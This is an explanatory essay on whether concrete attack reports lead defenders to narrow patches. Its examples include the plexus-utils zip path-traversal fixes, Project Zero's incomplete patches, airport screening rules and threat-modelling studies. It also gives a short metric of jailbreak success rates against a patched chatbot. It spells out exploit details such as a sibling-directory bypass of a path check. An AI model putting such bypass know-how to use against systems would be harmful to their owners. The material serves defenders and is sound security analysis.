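# Do concrete attack scenarios lead defenders to fix instances instead of classes?

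## Instances, classes and how the breadth of a fix is measured

Defenders of computer systems often learn of a weakness through one particular attack. For example, a researcher sends a software company a file that crashes its program. A red team, which attacks a system with its owner's permission, writes up how it got into a bank's network. A user posts a jailbreak, a prompt that makes an AI model give help its developer trained it to refuse. The defenders then change the system to stop that attack, but the change may not stop similar ones.

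A *narrow fix* blocks the attack the defender was shown but not related attacks. One explanation for narrow fixes is that a specific, vivid attack draws the defender's attention to its details, and the defender repairs those details. Narrow fixes can also have causes unrelated to concreteness. The defender may have a deadline, an employer who counts closed tickets, or an acceptance test that only reruns the original attack. Sometimes nobody knows a broader remedy. If concrete attacks do mislead defenders, organisations should plan from general categories of attack instead. If they don't, giving up concrete attacks would deprive defenders of their most convincing evidence for no benefit.

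### One flaw and its two fixes

A small flaw in the Java library plexus-utils shows what the terms mean. Maven, a system for building Java software, uses the library, and its Expand component unpacks zip archives. Every file in an archive has an entry name, which can include directories and `..`, which operating systems interpret as "the directory above". Until 2016, Expand joined the entry name to the extraction directory and wrote the file to the resulting path, even if that was outside the extraction directory. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automatic repair of security flaws, traces what happened next.

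Suppose a user unpacks an archive into `/tmp/x/target`. An entry named `../escape.txt` resolves to `/tmp/x/escape.txt`, one level above the directory the user chose, and Expand writes it there. Programmers call this path traversal, or "zip slip" when it happens through an archive.

An *attack scenario* is a specific account, which may be imagined, demonstrated or observed, of who attacks, by what steps and to what end. For example, an attacker publishes an archive, a company's build server unpacks it, and one entry overwrites a script that the server runs an hour later. An *instance* is one particular attack or flaw, such as the archive containing `../escape.txt`. If someone supplies that archive to demonstrate the flaw, it is also a *proof of concept*. The *class* is all attacks that exploit the same underlying weakness, here every entry name that makes Expand write outside the extraction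 directory. A *variant* is a member of the class that differs in form from the instance the defender saw.

The 2016 fix made Expand reject an entry unless the full path of the resolved file started with the full path of the extraction directory. In November 2025 the project replaced this check with a stricter one. The two checks behave as follows.

| Entry name | Where it resolves | Before 2016 | 2016 check | 2025 check |
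|---|---|---|---|---|
| `docs/readme.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/docs/readme.txt` | written | written | written |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | written | rejected | rejected |
| `../../escape.txt` | `/tmp/escape.txt` | written | rejected | rejected |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | written | written | rejected |

The path in the last row, `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, passes the 2016 check because Java's `startsWith` function compares characters and ignores where directory names end. The check rejects `/tmp/x/escape.txt`, which differs from `/tmp/x/target` at the eighth character. But `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` matches all thirteen characters of `/tmp/x/target`. The comparison stops there, before `_EVIL`, so the file lands in a sibling of the permitted directory.

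The 2025 check first converts both paths to canonical form, which resolves any `..` and any symbolic links. Then it compares the file's path with the directory's path plus a separator, `/tmp/x/target/`. The fourteenth character of the sibling's path is an underscore where a slash should be, and Expand rejects the entry. (A further condition admits a path equal to the directory itself, which has no slash at the end.)

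The 2016 change was a narrow fix. The 2025 change is, as far as anyone has shown, a *class-level fix*, meaning one that blocks the whole class, usually by removing the weakness or whatever the attacker gains from it. The 2016 maintainers had found the right weakness and the right line of code, but they drew the boundary in slightly the wrong place.

Ordinary testing would not have shown them the problem. The later patch, which openSUSE's *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* (2025) reproduces in full, comes with four tests. Three use malicious archives, whose paths lead out through parent directories, to an absolute location, or to a directory with a similar name. The fourth uses a harmless archive that has to unpack normally. The 2016 check handles all of them correctly except the similar name. A maintainer who had tried the two obvious attacks in 2016 would have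 seen both fail and had good reason to close the ticket.

### Where the class ends

Whether the 2016 fix is narrow depends on how the class is defined. The check blocks every entry that lands in a directory above the target but misses some that land elsewhere outside it, so the fix is narrow only if the class includes all entries that land outside the target. This broader definition is better because it follows what the user wanted protected, but somebody still has to state it.

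The class can also be defined to extend beyond one program. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a documentation page for its code-scanning tool, describes the missing separator as a type of flaw to look for in any Java code. Java already has a comparison that avoids the flaw by working on whole path components. On that wider definition, neither plexus-utils fix is class-level, since each repaired a single copy of a common mistake. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-24569* (2024), the Pixee Java Code Security Toolkit, a library meant to help programmers secure their code, had the same gap in its zip-checking function.

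Path traversal as a whole is a wider class still. MITRE, which maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, divides it in *CWE-22* into relative traversal (through `..`) and absolute traversal (through a full path such as `/usr/local/bin`). The entry's notes give two reasons why people draw the boundaries of a class wrongly. Security people tend to name flaws after the attacker's manipulation instead of the underlying weakness, so some use "directory traversal" only where `..` appears. Reports are also often incomplete. A researcher may show that `..\` works and never try `../`, which leaves the defender unsure how far the flaw extends.

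The catalogue uses "Class" and "Variant" differently from the definitions above, as names for levels of abstraction. MITRE's *CWE-25*, a "Variant", is therefore a narrow type of weakness, not a single attack related to another.

### Correct and comprehensive patches

Software security has established terms for the same problem. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone of Project Zero, Google's team for finding previously unknown flaws, calls a patch *correct* if it no longer allows any exploitation of the vulnerability, and *comprehensive* if it applies that fix everywhere it is needed, covering all the variants. A patch is *complete* only if it is both. Stone reports that vendors often block only the path that the proof of concept used.

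A patch can stop the original exploit and still not be "correct". Microsoft's June 2020 patch for a flaw in the Windows printing component splwow64 is an example. Attackers had been sending the component raw memory pointers of their own choosing. The patch replaced the pointers with offsets, which attackers could also choose, so the flaw remained and only the way to trigger it changed. That patch was incorrect by Stone's standard and a narrow fix in the terms used here. Microsoft's first patch for one Internet Explorer flaw in 2019 left the original proof of concept working, so it was a failed fix and is not evidence about narrowness.

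The plexus-utils check can fall on either side of Stone's line, depending on what counts as "the vulnerability". If it is the unguarded write in Expand, the 2016 patch was incorrect, because an attacker could still exploit that write. If it is the climb to a parent directory, the patch was correct but not comprehensive, because it missed the sibling-path variant. The label itself matters little, but two people who count "incomplete patches" can reach different totals from the same history. Stone concedes that one Chrome flaw on the 2020 list of earlier relatives is arguably not a variant.

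### Measuring breadth

The most direct measure is *held-out coverage*. Someone collects variants of an attack and keeps them from the defender while the defender makes the fix. Afterwards the tester runs each one against the repaired system. Iranmanesh and colleagues allow three outcomes: the attack still works, the system blocks it, or the run is inconclusive because of a timeout, a failed build or some other breakdown. Coverage leaves the inconclusive runs out:

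coverage = blocked ÷ (blocked + still working)

In an invented case with ten held-out variants, the repaired program blocks six, two still work, and two runs time out. Coverage is 6 ÷ (6 + 2), or 75 per cent. A tester who counted the timeouts as blocked would report 80 per cent. The same mistake matters more when a patch is so bad that the program no longer compiles. All ten runs would then end without a successful attack, and the tester would report 100 per cent. Under the formula, the patch would get no score because there are no conclusive runs.

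The measured breadth of a fix also depends on how results are combined across flaws. Suppose one flaw has a single held-out variant, which the fix blocks, and another has nine, of which the fix blocks three. Averaging the two flaws' rates gives 67 per cent, while pooling the ten variants gives 40 per cent. Both are valid, but the average describes the typical flaw and the pooled rate describes the typical attack path. Iranmanesh and colleagues report both measures and make the average their main result.

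Coverage is most likely to mislead when few variants are tested. A fix that blocks only half of its class has a one in eight chance of blocking all of three randomly chosen variants and showing perfect coverage. With ten variants, the chance drops to about one in a thousand. Real test sets aren't random, because people write them and think of the obvious variants first. The formula also gives every variant the same weight, although some are more useful to attackers than others. To use the sibling path in plexus-utils, for example, an attacker has to know or guess the name of the extraction directory, which `../escape.txt` doesn't require.

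The measured breadth of a fix also depends on which attack paths are counted. For the 2016 plexus-utils fix, the test collection of Iranmanesh and colleagues holds three attack paths that the fix closes and one that it leaves open. The fix scores 100 per cent on the first three, zero on the fourth and 75 per cent on all four, so a vendor and a critic could cite different figures and both be accurate. Iranmanesh and colleagues keep the two sets apart and state what counts as a variant. It must exercise the same reported weakness and cross the same security boundary, but may use a different payload, encoding, entry point or sibling path. Any coverage figure without such a statement is hard to interpret.

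For AI models and their filters, where the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, the natural measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve their aim against a given defence. The breadth of a fix then shows in the *gap* between the success rates of attacks the defender has seen and those they have not. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot after a jailbreak report. The reported prompt worked in 90 out of 100 attempts before the update and works in 2 out of 100 after it. Held-out rewordings worked in 80 out of 100 before and work in 60 out of 100 after. The gap after the update is 58 percentage points, which is a sign of a narrow fix, though the update helped somewhat with the rewordings.

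The gap alone can make a useless defence look good. If a second developer changes nothing of substance, and prompts of both kinds still succeed against the chatbot 60 per cent of the time, the gap is zero. A report of the gap therefore has to include the success rates before and after the fix.

A low success rate on unseen attacks is also weak evidence of a broad fix if the attacks never adapt. Someone who writes variants before the fix exists cannot target its weak points, but a real attacker can study the fix. Stone describes how Sergei Glazunov, also of Project Zero, examined Chrome's patch for a flaw in its JavaScript engine. The flaw concerned loops that count up or down by a fixed step. The patch relied on the step staying the same while the loop ran, but a program can change it. Altering a couple of lines revived the exploit. A list of triggers collected before the patch might easily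 have contained none that changed the step midway, and the patch would then have scored well.

*Recurrence* can be measured without an experiment, by counting over time how often the same weakness has to be fixed again, or how long the gap stays open. In plexus-utils it stayed open for nine and a half years. But recurrence partly reflects how hard people look. Iranmanesh and colleagues re-examined official fixes that had left a path open and could establish the later history of 23 such gaps. The projects had since closed 14 of them, after a median of just over two years, and nine were still open in August 2026. Counting only second fixes would have missed those nine.

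Dates also cause problems, because public vulnerability records often appear long after the code has changed. GitLab's *CVE-2022-4244* (2023), the advisory for the original plexus-utils flaw, is dated September 2023, seven years after the first fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), the entry for the remaining gap, is dated March 2026. An analyst using only these two records would conclude that the weakness came back after two and a half years. Even the code history gives only a rough idea of users' exposure. In one project that Iranmanesh and colleagues examined, the better fix came 13 days after the incomplete one, but two releases still went out with the gap.

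Defenders ultimately care about *attacker effort*, meaning how much work the next successful attack takes. It might be measured in attempts, hours, money or lines of changed code. Stone uses lines of code, noting that some of the exploits attackers used in 2020 differed from earlier ones by only a line or two. That is vivid evidence of a narrow fix, but line counts are a poor measure of effort because a one-line change can take a month to find. Stone also says of the Chrome flaw that getting from a one-line trigger to a usable exploit is quite a long process.

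A tester can measure effort more directly by having an attacker target the repaired system and recording how long the next success takes. Unlike a fixed test set, an attacker can adapt to the fix. But the attacker eventually runs out of time or money, so failing to find another attack is a result for only that attacker and budget, and a more skilled attacker may find one quickly. Counting successes can instead make a fix look narrower than it is, because two exploits that look different may be the same trick in another encoding.

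### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Three claims about narrow fixes are logically independent, though discussions tend to conflate them: that narrow fixes are common, that concrete scenarios cause them, and that class-level methods do better. Narrow fixes might be common because vendors accept any patch that stops the reported exploit, in which case withholding the exploit from engineers would change nothing. Concrete scenarios might narrow people's thinking even if every available class-level method required too many resources to use.

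To show that narrow fixes are common, one needs a sample of fixes that were not selected for having failed, a stated class boundary, and held-out variants to test them with. Studies of real attacks usually have a different denominator. Stone found that 6 of the 24 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists) detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already public. This shows that narrow fixes do harm, but a quarter of exploits does not directly measure the share of fixes that are narrow. If vendors had fixed 1,000 flaws in the preceding years and attackers had bypassed six of those fixes, the failure rate would be 0.6 per cent. It could also be far higher if most narrow fixes never attract an attacker.

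The *causal* claim requires the most evidence. Researchers must compare defenders who receive the concrete scenario with defenders who receive the same information about the weakness without it, and judge both groups on the same held-out variants. Ideally, they assign defenders to the groups at random. They must also keep deadlines, tools and the acceptance test the same across the groups or, better, vary them separately. For example, a tester can rerun the exploit as the acceptance test for engineers who never saw it, which separates the effect of seeing an attack from the effect of being graded on one. Iranmanesh and colleagues run something close to this comparison with AI agents as the defenders.

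A narrow fix is not, by itself, evidence that a concrete attack scenario produced it. The fix to plexus-utils blocked one attack and missed a closely related one, but the original report described no attack. Weimer (2013), in *plexus-utils*, an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, observed only that Expand "does not guard against directory traversal" and that people expect such protection from unpacking tools. This describes the whole class. The maintainer who wrote the fix may well have been thinking of the standard `../` example, which every programmer in the field knows. This one case can't refute the claim that concrete scenarios lead to narrow fixes.

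The same episode suggests an effect in the opposite direction. Weimer filed the report in April 2013. Two years later another developer closed it as a "feature request" and forwarded it to the library's maintainers, and the fix arrived in May 2016. A working exploit might have led to a faster fix. If so, a fair experiment has to count the defenders who fix nothing. Suppose ten teams receive an exploit and all of them ship a patch, with average coverage of 60 per cent. Ten other teams receive only a description; five ship a patch with 90 per cent coverage, and five ship nothing. The description produces better patches, with 90 per cent coverage against 60, but average coverage over all ten teams is only 45 per cent, because the five that shipped nothing count as zero. An organisation deciding what to show its engineers needs the average over all teams.

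The claim that class-level methods *do better* needs a comparison of methods on the same class of attack, including their side effects. Coverage alone is not enough, because a program that refuses every archive also blocks every malicious one. The harmless archive among the four tests in the 2025 patch is therefore as necessary as the malicious ones. Sometimes the drastic remedy is the right one. Weimer proposed removing Expand because it appeared to have no users left, and removal would have closed the sibling path three years before anyone wrote the check that missed it. For components that do have users, as most do, the comparison has to include how much work the broader method takes to build, what legitimate use it prevents, and how it fails. The Pixee toolkit illustrates the last point. A shared security library can repair a mistake for every program that uses it, but as long as the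 library itself contains the mistake, all of those programs inherit it.

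## How a vivid scenario shapes security planning

Security planners often have no reported attack to work from, so they imagine attacks and decide which ones are worth paying to prevent. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer who writes about security policy, complained in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005) that officials were preparing for "specific movie plots", such as anthrax from crop dusters, poisoned milk or terrorists in scuba gear, and neglecting terrorism in general.

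### The argument against movie plots

A defence built for one plot helps only if somebody attempts that plot. If a government spends billions on protecting subways and the bombers choose a bus, it has wasted the money. If they chose the bus because the subway was guarded, the spending moved the attack without preventing it. Schneier would spend the money on intelligence and investigation, which can stop terrorists whatever they are planning, and on emergency response, which limits the harm from any attack.

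Schneier repeated the argument in 2008 in *A Fetishistic Approach to Security Is a Perverse Way to Keep Us Safe*, and made the stronger claim that a terrorist loses nothing by switching targets. But he also granted that aircraft deserve special protection, because a small bomb can kill everyone on board. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group will carry out one attack, and that a bomb would kill 200 people on a plane or 20 on a bus. Keeping the group off the plane saves 180 lives even if it bombs the bus instead. The benefit of a defence is the difference in harm between the attack it blocks and the attacker's next-best option. There is no benefit if the attacker can get the same bomb onto the same plane by hiding it in a different item of clothing. Easy switching is therefore a strong objection to a narrow fix, but a weaker one to protecting a kind of target where an attack would be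 unusually deadly.

Attackers sometimes switch to another method or target when one is blocked, but not always. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly counts of terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures against ordinary crime, such as better locks and street lighting. Crime moved elsewhere in only about a quarter of the observations, and in about as many the benefit spread to places or offences that the measure had not targeted. Terrorists may be more determined than burglars, but a planner can't assume that every blocked attack will reappear in another form.

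Schneier attributes movie-plot planning partly to people responding to stories more than to data and judging an event more probable when they can easily picture it. His 2005 essay also describes causes unrelated to imagination. Politicians want to do something visible. A tunnel manager is responsible only for that tunnel, and has done the job even if terrorists bomb another one. Everyone in charge of security expects the public to judge them in hindsight, and "we didn't know the target" won't satisfy anyone. Officials with these incentives would defend against the last attack even if vivid scenarios didn't influence them.

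### Shoes and liquids

The airport rules are Schneier's main examples. In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives in his shoes on an American Airlines flight. According to Travel Weekly's *It's official*, US airports began having passengers remove their shoes after that attempt, and the practice became formal policy in 2006.

Making passengers remove their shoes is a narrow fix if the class of attack is explosives worn onto a plane. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with explosives sewn into his underwear, which a shoe check would not have found. The device caught fire but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

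The 2008 essay presents such cases as a sequence in which each ban pushes terrorists to the next method, from knives to box-cutters to shoe bombs to liquid explosives. The order of events is weak evidence that the bans caused these changes. Ramzi Yousef planted a liquid bomb on a Philippine Airlines flight in 1994, killing a passenger, seven years before Reid's attempted shoe bombing. Terrorists already knew the method, and the 2006 plotters may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to shoe screening.

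The history of the shoe rule also suggests that vividness was not its main cause. In 2005 Schneier wrote that the Department of Homeland Security might relax airport rules because the plots behind them no longer captured the imagination. A year later the government made shoe removal a formal requirement. A new plot involving liquids may explain that decision, but it hardly explains why the rule lasted another nineteen years. The fear of blame that Schneier describes is a better explanation. Keeping the rule only makes queues longer, but an official who drops it risks being held responsible for the next shoe bomb.

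The United States dropped its shoes-off rule in July 2025. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, credited better technology and several layers of screening, as Michigan Public reported in *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). In principle, this replaced a rule about one hiding place with general detection. But a classified audit based on covert tests found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its shoes on policy* (2026). Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, still told a House hearing in November 2026 that the change had never put travellers at risk, as Price (2026) reported in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*. If the audit is right, the general method fails at the same hiding place the original attack used. Anyone who replaces a narrow fix with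 a broader one should therefore test the new fix against the original attack.

In August 2006 British police arrested a group that planned to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives. Schneier credits intelligence work for the arrests and thinks they would have happened whatever the group's target or tactic. Airports nevertheless restricted liquids, and soon set a limit of 100 millilitres per container. Scientific American's *Heathrow dropped its 100-ml liquids rule. This scanner tech made it possible* gives a technical reason for the restriction: airport scanners of the time produced flat X-ray images in which shampoo and a dangerous liquid could look alike, so screeners could not reliably check what a bottle contained.

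Newer scanners take about 720 X-ray images from around the bag and combine them into a three-dimensional model, which lets screeners judge the density and composition of the contents. Heathrow finished installing these machines in January 2026 and now allows containers of up to two litres. CBS News reported in *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* that the old limit was still in force in the United States in September 2026. For most of the time it has existed, then, the liquids rule was a workaround, used because no remedy for the whole class of attacks was available. A planner who had considered only the general category of "explosives in hand luggage" would have been limited by the same scanners.

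The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is even stronger evidence against the idea that vivid scenarios produce narrow fixes. The attacks led to a ban on small blades, which Schneier mocks, but also to reinforced cockpit doors, which US regulators required on airliners by 2003. The ban targeted one kind of weapon, while a locked door keeps a hijacker away from the controls whether he has a box-cutter, a gun or a broken bottle. These doors can also keep out the crew. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain.

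Schneier's preferred measures can fail too. Abdulmutallab's father warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him five weeks before the flight, but he was still able to board. Emergency response can do little for a plane that explodes in the air. The airport cases are better evidence for combining general and specific defences than for giving up specific ones.

### Which imagined attacks deserve attention

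Two readers objected in the comments on Schneier's blog post *Movie-Plot Threats* (2005) that high-profile attacks attract copycats, so it makes sense to check shoes for a while after a shoe bomb. One wanted the checks to be temporary, and the other warned that security staff might become too focused on the last attack method.

These were only comments on a blog, but some evidence supports them. *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (Holden, 1986) found that successful hijackings in the United States led to further attempts of the same kind. In Reid's case, there was already a second shoe bomb, which Saajid Badat, another British man, had agreed to detonate on a different flight that December before he backed out. There was reason to check shoes in early 2002, since at least two people had recently prepared to carry out the plot.

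A narrow fix can therefore be worth making as a first step. How long it stays worthwhile depends on how easily attackers can copy or change the known method. Reid's method required explosives, training and a volunteer. Copying a published software exploit may require only a download, so blocking that exact exploit can protect many users even if variants still work.

Planners still need a way to choose among the many scenarios that come from intelligence reports and red-team brainstorming. *Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009), a RAND paper, proposes two steps. Planners first decide whether each new threat is a "niche threat" that existing security efforts can address. They then rank the remaining threats, which are too unusual for those efforts or stand out in likelihood or consequences, by how easily an attacker could carry them out.

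Faced with Schneier's scuba diver scenario, a port that already controls who can approach its piers, from land or water, may only need to add divers to its guards' training. If its sensors and patrols cover only the surface, the scenario has exposed a real gap. The port would then compare that gap with its others, and a gate that anyone could drive a truck through would probably come first.

This procedure uses a concrete scenario to test a general defence rather than building a defence around the scenario. It also keeps planners from chasing every new idea at once. It is weakest when planners judge whether existing measures already cover a threat. Someone who believes that "the scanners handle explosives" will assume existing screening covers a shoe bomb, and will be wrong if the scanners can't detect explosives inside shoes. Ranking plots by ease of execution has a similar problem, because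 planners may mistake a plot that is easy to imagine for one that is easy to carry out.

### Omission, fixation and comparison

Psychologists have studied several of the mental habits behind Schneier's argument, though mostly outside security. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) had college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge how often people die from 41 causes. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also judged some causes to be more common than others that were equally frequent. For example, they overestimated deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimated deaths from diabetes and asthma. This supports Schneier's point that people give dramatic events too much weight, but it doesn't show what they would do to prevent them.

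An experiment on omitted causes comes closer to a planner's task. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six specific branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 failures and divided them among the branches. Other groups did the same with a diagram missing three of the specific branches.

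People who saw the full diagram put about 8 of the 100 failures under "all other problems" and a total of 39 under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. One shortened version left out those three branches, so people who saw it should have put about 47 failures under "all other problems". They put 14 there. Most of the rest went to the branches they could see, with the battery's share rising from 26 to 43 and the fuel system's from 19 to 31. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still put only about half as many failures under "all other problems" as they should have.

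Later work supports the explanation that people neglect what doesn't come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against the possibilities that participants were unsure which branch a cause belonged to or that they trusted the diagram to be complete. They identified how easily causes came to mind as a broad threat to such estimates, and uncertainty about the categories as an additional problem. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't fully correct for the missing branches.

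A planner given three attack scenarios may likewise underrate other threats. But the researchers varied how complete the list was, not how vivid its entries were. "Defective ignition system" is a category, and not a vivid one. A list of general threat categories with one missing could mislead its users in the same way, so the experiment is a warning about incomplete lists of any kind.

In *Design Fixation*, Jansson and Smith (1991) gave engineering students design problems, such as a car-mounted bicycle rack and a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them a sample design with deliberate flaws. Both groups produced similar numbers of designs, but those who had seen the sample reproduced more of its features, including the flaws. The instructions for the cup ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the sample had both, and students who saw it were more likely to include them. Jansson and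 Smith also found fixation among professional engineers.

Examples also have benefits. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or Inspiration?*, combined 43 studies of examples in design. Seeing examples led people to copy from them and explore fewer kinds of idea, but their ideas could be more original, especially when the examples were few and unusual. Applied to security, this would mean searching a smaller area more deeply, which is useful if the defender has picked the right area.

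The comparison with security is loose because Jansson and Smith's participants saw a possible solution, while a defender reading an attack scenario sees a problem. Copying features of the sample cup is more like copying a flawed patch from another project. A defender who fixates on an attack would make a different mistake, treating an incidental detail of the attack as the thing to block.

Gick and Holyoak studied that mistake directly in their research on analogies. They used a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About a tenth of people find it unaided. Among people who have first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads,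 about 30 per cent find it without a hint, and about 75 per cent do once someone suggests using the story. Most readers had the relevant knowledge but didn't see that it applied.

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tried to make that knowledge easier to transfer. It helped to give people two stories with the same underlying solution and have them describe the similarities. About 45 per cent of them then solved the tumour problem without a hint, against about 21 per cent of those who compared one relevant story with an irrelevant one. People who described the shared principle well were the most likely to succeed. Asking people to summarise a single story didn't help, and neither did adding a statement of the general principle to that story.

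Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found the same advantage in negotiation training. Students read two cases that illustrated one bargaining strategy. Those asked to compare the cases used the strategy more often in a later negotiation than those who studied them separately. In a 1999 experiment by the same researchers, management students who compared cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy. Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, combined 57 experiments and found that comparing cases outperformed other ways of studying by an average of half a standard deviation.

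Two concrete stories helped a good deal, while a single story with its principle attached helped little, so these results don't favour removing concrete examples. A security team could do the equivalent by studying two attacks that look different but share a weakness, and writing down what they have in common before designing the fix. A maintainer of plexus-utils, the Java library whose 2016 fix missed a sibling directory, might have compared `../escape.txt` with `../target_EVIL/f`. Both paths write outside the permitted directory, but only the first writes to the directory above it.

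Few if any of the participants in these experiments were security staff. They were mainly students, along with members of a civic group, car mechanics and some engineers. They worked for an hour or so on problems that no opponent was trying to make harder. Security staff know more about their subject, and in the experiments such knowledge reduced the omission effect but did not remove it. Security staff also face opponents, deadlines and managers, and the experiments don't show how those change the result.

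### What threat-modelling methods find

Software teams have procedures meant to keep them from depending on whichever attack comes to mind. *Threat modelling* means working systematically through what could go wrong in a system, usually before building it. An *attack tree* has an attacker's goal at the top and branches downwards into ways of achieving it. A *misuse case* adds hostile users, and what they might do, to a diagram of what legitimate users do. Checklists such as Microsoft's STRIDE give general types of threat to consider for each part of the system.

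*Experimental Comparison of Attack Trees and Misuse Cases for Security Threat Identification* (Opdahl and Sindre, 2009) reports two experiments, with 28 and 35 participants. Each person used both methods, on different tasks and in varying order. Participants found more threats with attack trees, particularly when they had no ready-made diagram of legitimate use. They liked the two methods about equally, and how much they liked a method did not predict how well they did with it. *Comparing Attack Trees and Misuse Cases in an Industrial Setting* (Karpati et al., 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace. The practitioners again tended to find more threats with attack trees, but misuse cases drew their attention to threats from earlier stages of development.

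A longer list of threats may contain mistakes and still omit most of what matters. *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured both problems by having 57 master's students apply the STRIDE checklist in teams and comparing their results with a reference list. About 81 per cent of the threats the teams reported were valid, but the teams found only about 36 per cent of the threats on the reference list. They identified fewer than two valid threats an hour.

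How people apply the categories also matters. In *Two Architectural Threat Analysis Techniques Compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) had 110 students use one of two versions of STRIDE. Students who examined the system component by component found about 62 per cent of the known threats, while those who examined the interactions between components found about 49 per cent. In both groups, roughly four in ten reported threats were wrong, about twice the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different systems and grading, so we can't tell from these figures whether one study's students were better than the other's.

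None of these experiments isolates the effect of concreteness. Attack trees can be quite specific, and a checklist user still has to imagine how "tampering" would happen in a particular database. The number of threats people find is also a poor measure of breadth, because ten ways to steal the same password may need only one fix, fewer than two unrelated threats would. Opdahl and Sindre recorded which types of threat people found, but this does not show how people would handle variants of an attack that they had not been shown.

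*An Experimental Comparison of Two Risk-Based Security Methods* (Labunets and colleagues, 2013) compared a diagram-based method with a text-based one, using 28 master's students. The students identified more threats with the diagrams, but the text method did slightly better at producing security requirements, which state what a system must do to stay secure. The method that identifies the most threats may therefore not produce the best remedies. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (De Gramatica and colleagues, 2015) studied air-traffic professionals. Participants without security expertise who used a catalogue proposed threats and controls of about the same quality as those proposed by security experts without one. Both studies assessed the proposals on paper, without building the controls and attacking them.

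In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens and colleagues (2018) taught a threat-modelling method to 25 staff of New York City's cyber-defence organisation, who then designed measures for the city's own systems. After 120 days, the measures put in place had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. Staff had also dealt with flaws in three public-facing servers. The study had no comparison group, so the organisation might have made some of these fixes without the training. The researchers counted the attacks that arrived during those months but did not also test the new defences against variants of them, so the breadth of the fixes is unknown.

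## How software vendors turn a reported exploit into a patch

A software vendor usually starts from an attack that already works. Someone sends in a proof of concept, or a security company finds an exploit in use. The vendor's engineers reproduce the failure, trace it to a mistake in the code and, if they have time, look for the same mistake elsewhere. They then write, test and release a change, often by a deadline someone else set. The fix can become narrow at any of these steps, and only some of them are affected by how concrete the report was.

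### From crash to release

Reproducing an exploit shows engineers where the program fails, but the mistake is often somewhere else, according to *SoK*, a survey of automated repair (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025). Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, studied 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel and found that the symptoms of the crash had misled some developers. In one case from 2015, the kernel crashed on a null pointer, a reference to nothing. The first patch tried to handle the pointer but did so incorrectly. The lasting fix was a lock, which stops two parts of the kernel from interfering with the same data.

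Engineers can also patch the right line of code but misjudge which values can reach it. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a Linux file system that read a count from disk and used it without checking it. The patch rejected counts above a maximum, but the program stored the count as a signed number, so a very large value could be read as a negative one and pass the check. A second patch followed 18 days later. Stone (2022) reports a similar mistake in Apple's fix for an iPhone display component, which checked that a size was not too large but set no minimum, and attackers exploited the omission. Rerunning an exploit that relied on an oversized number would not have exposed either problem.

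A concrete report seems most likely to do harm during the search for variants. Qi and colleagues observe that reports often identify a single attack path, so vendors patch that location and discover the others later. They don't show how common this is. Only 30 of the records they examined involve separate patches to several places in the same branch of a project, and in some of those the developers preferred small changes. Liu and colleagues describe similar oversights by developers who had understood the cause. For example, the fix for a 2016 flaw in many Linux file systems covered several of them but missed tmpfs, which keeps files in memory.

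A concrete exploit can also prompt a broad search. In 2022 Jann Horn of Project Zero heard a colleague describe an exploit that attackers had used against the graphics driver in Pixel phones. Horn began auditing the driver and found five more exploitable flaws in three weeks, according to his colleague Beer. But Horn's job is to find flaws, and he could spend three weeks on one driver, while an engineer at the vendor may have a queue of other reports.

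The vendor then tests the patch. If the acceptance test is the original proof of concept, a narrow fix passes. Qi and colleagues advise vendors to also check that the program still works and that the patch adds no new flaw, but a narrow fix can pass those checks too. Project Zero suggests showing the proposed patch to whoever reported the flaw, since that person already knows how to exploit it.

### Five flaws in JScript

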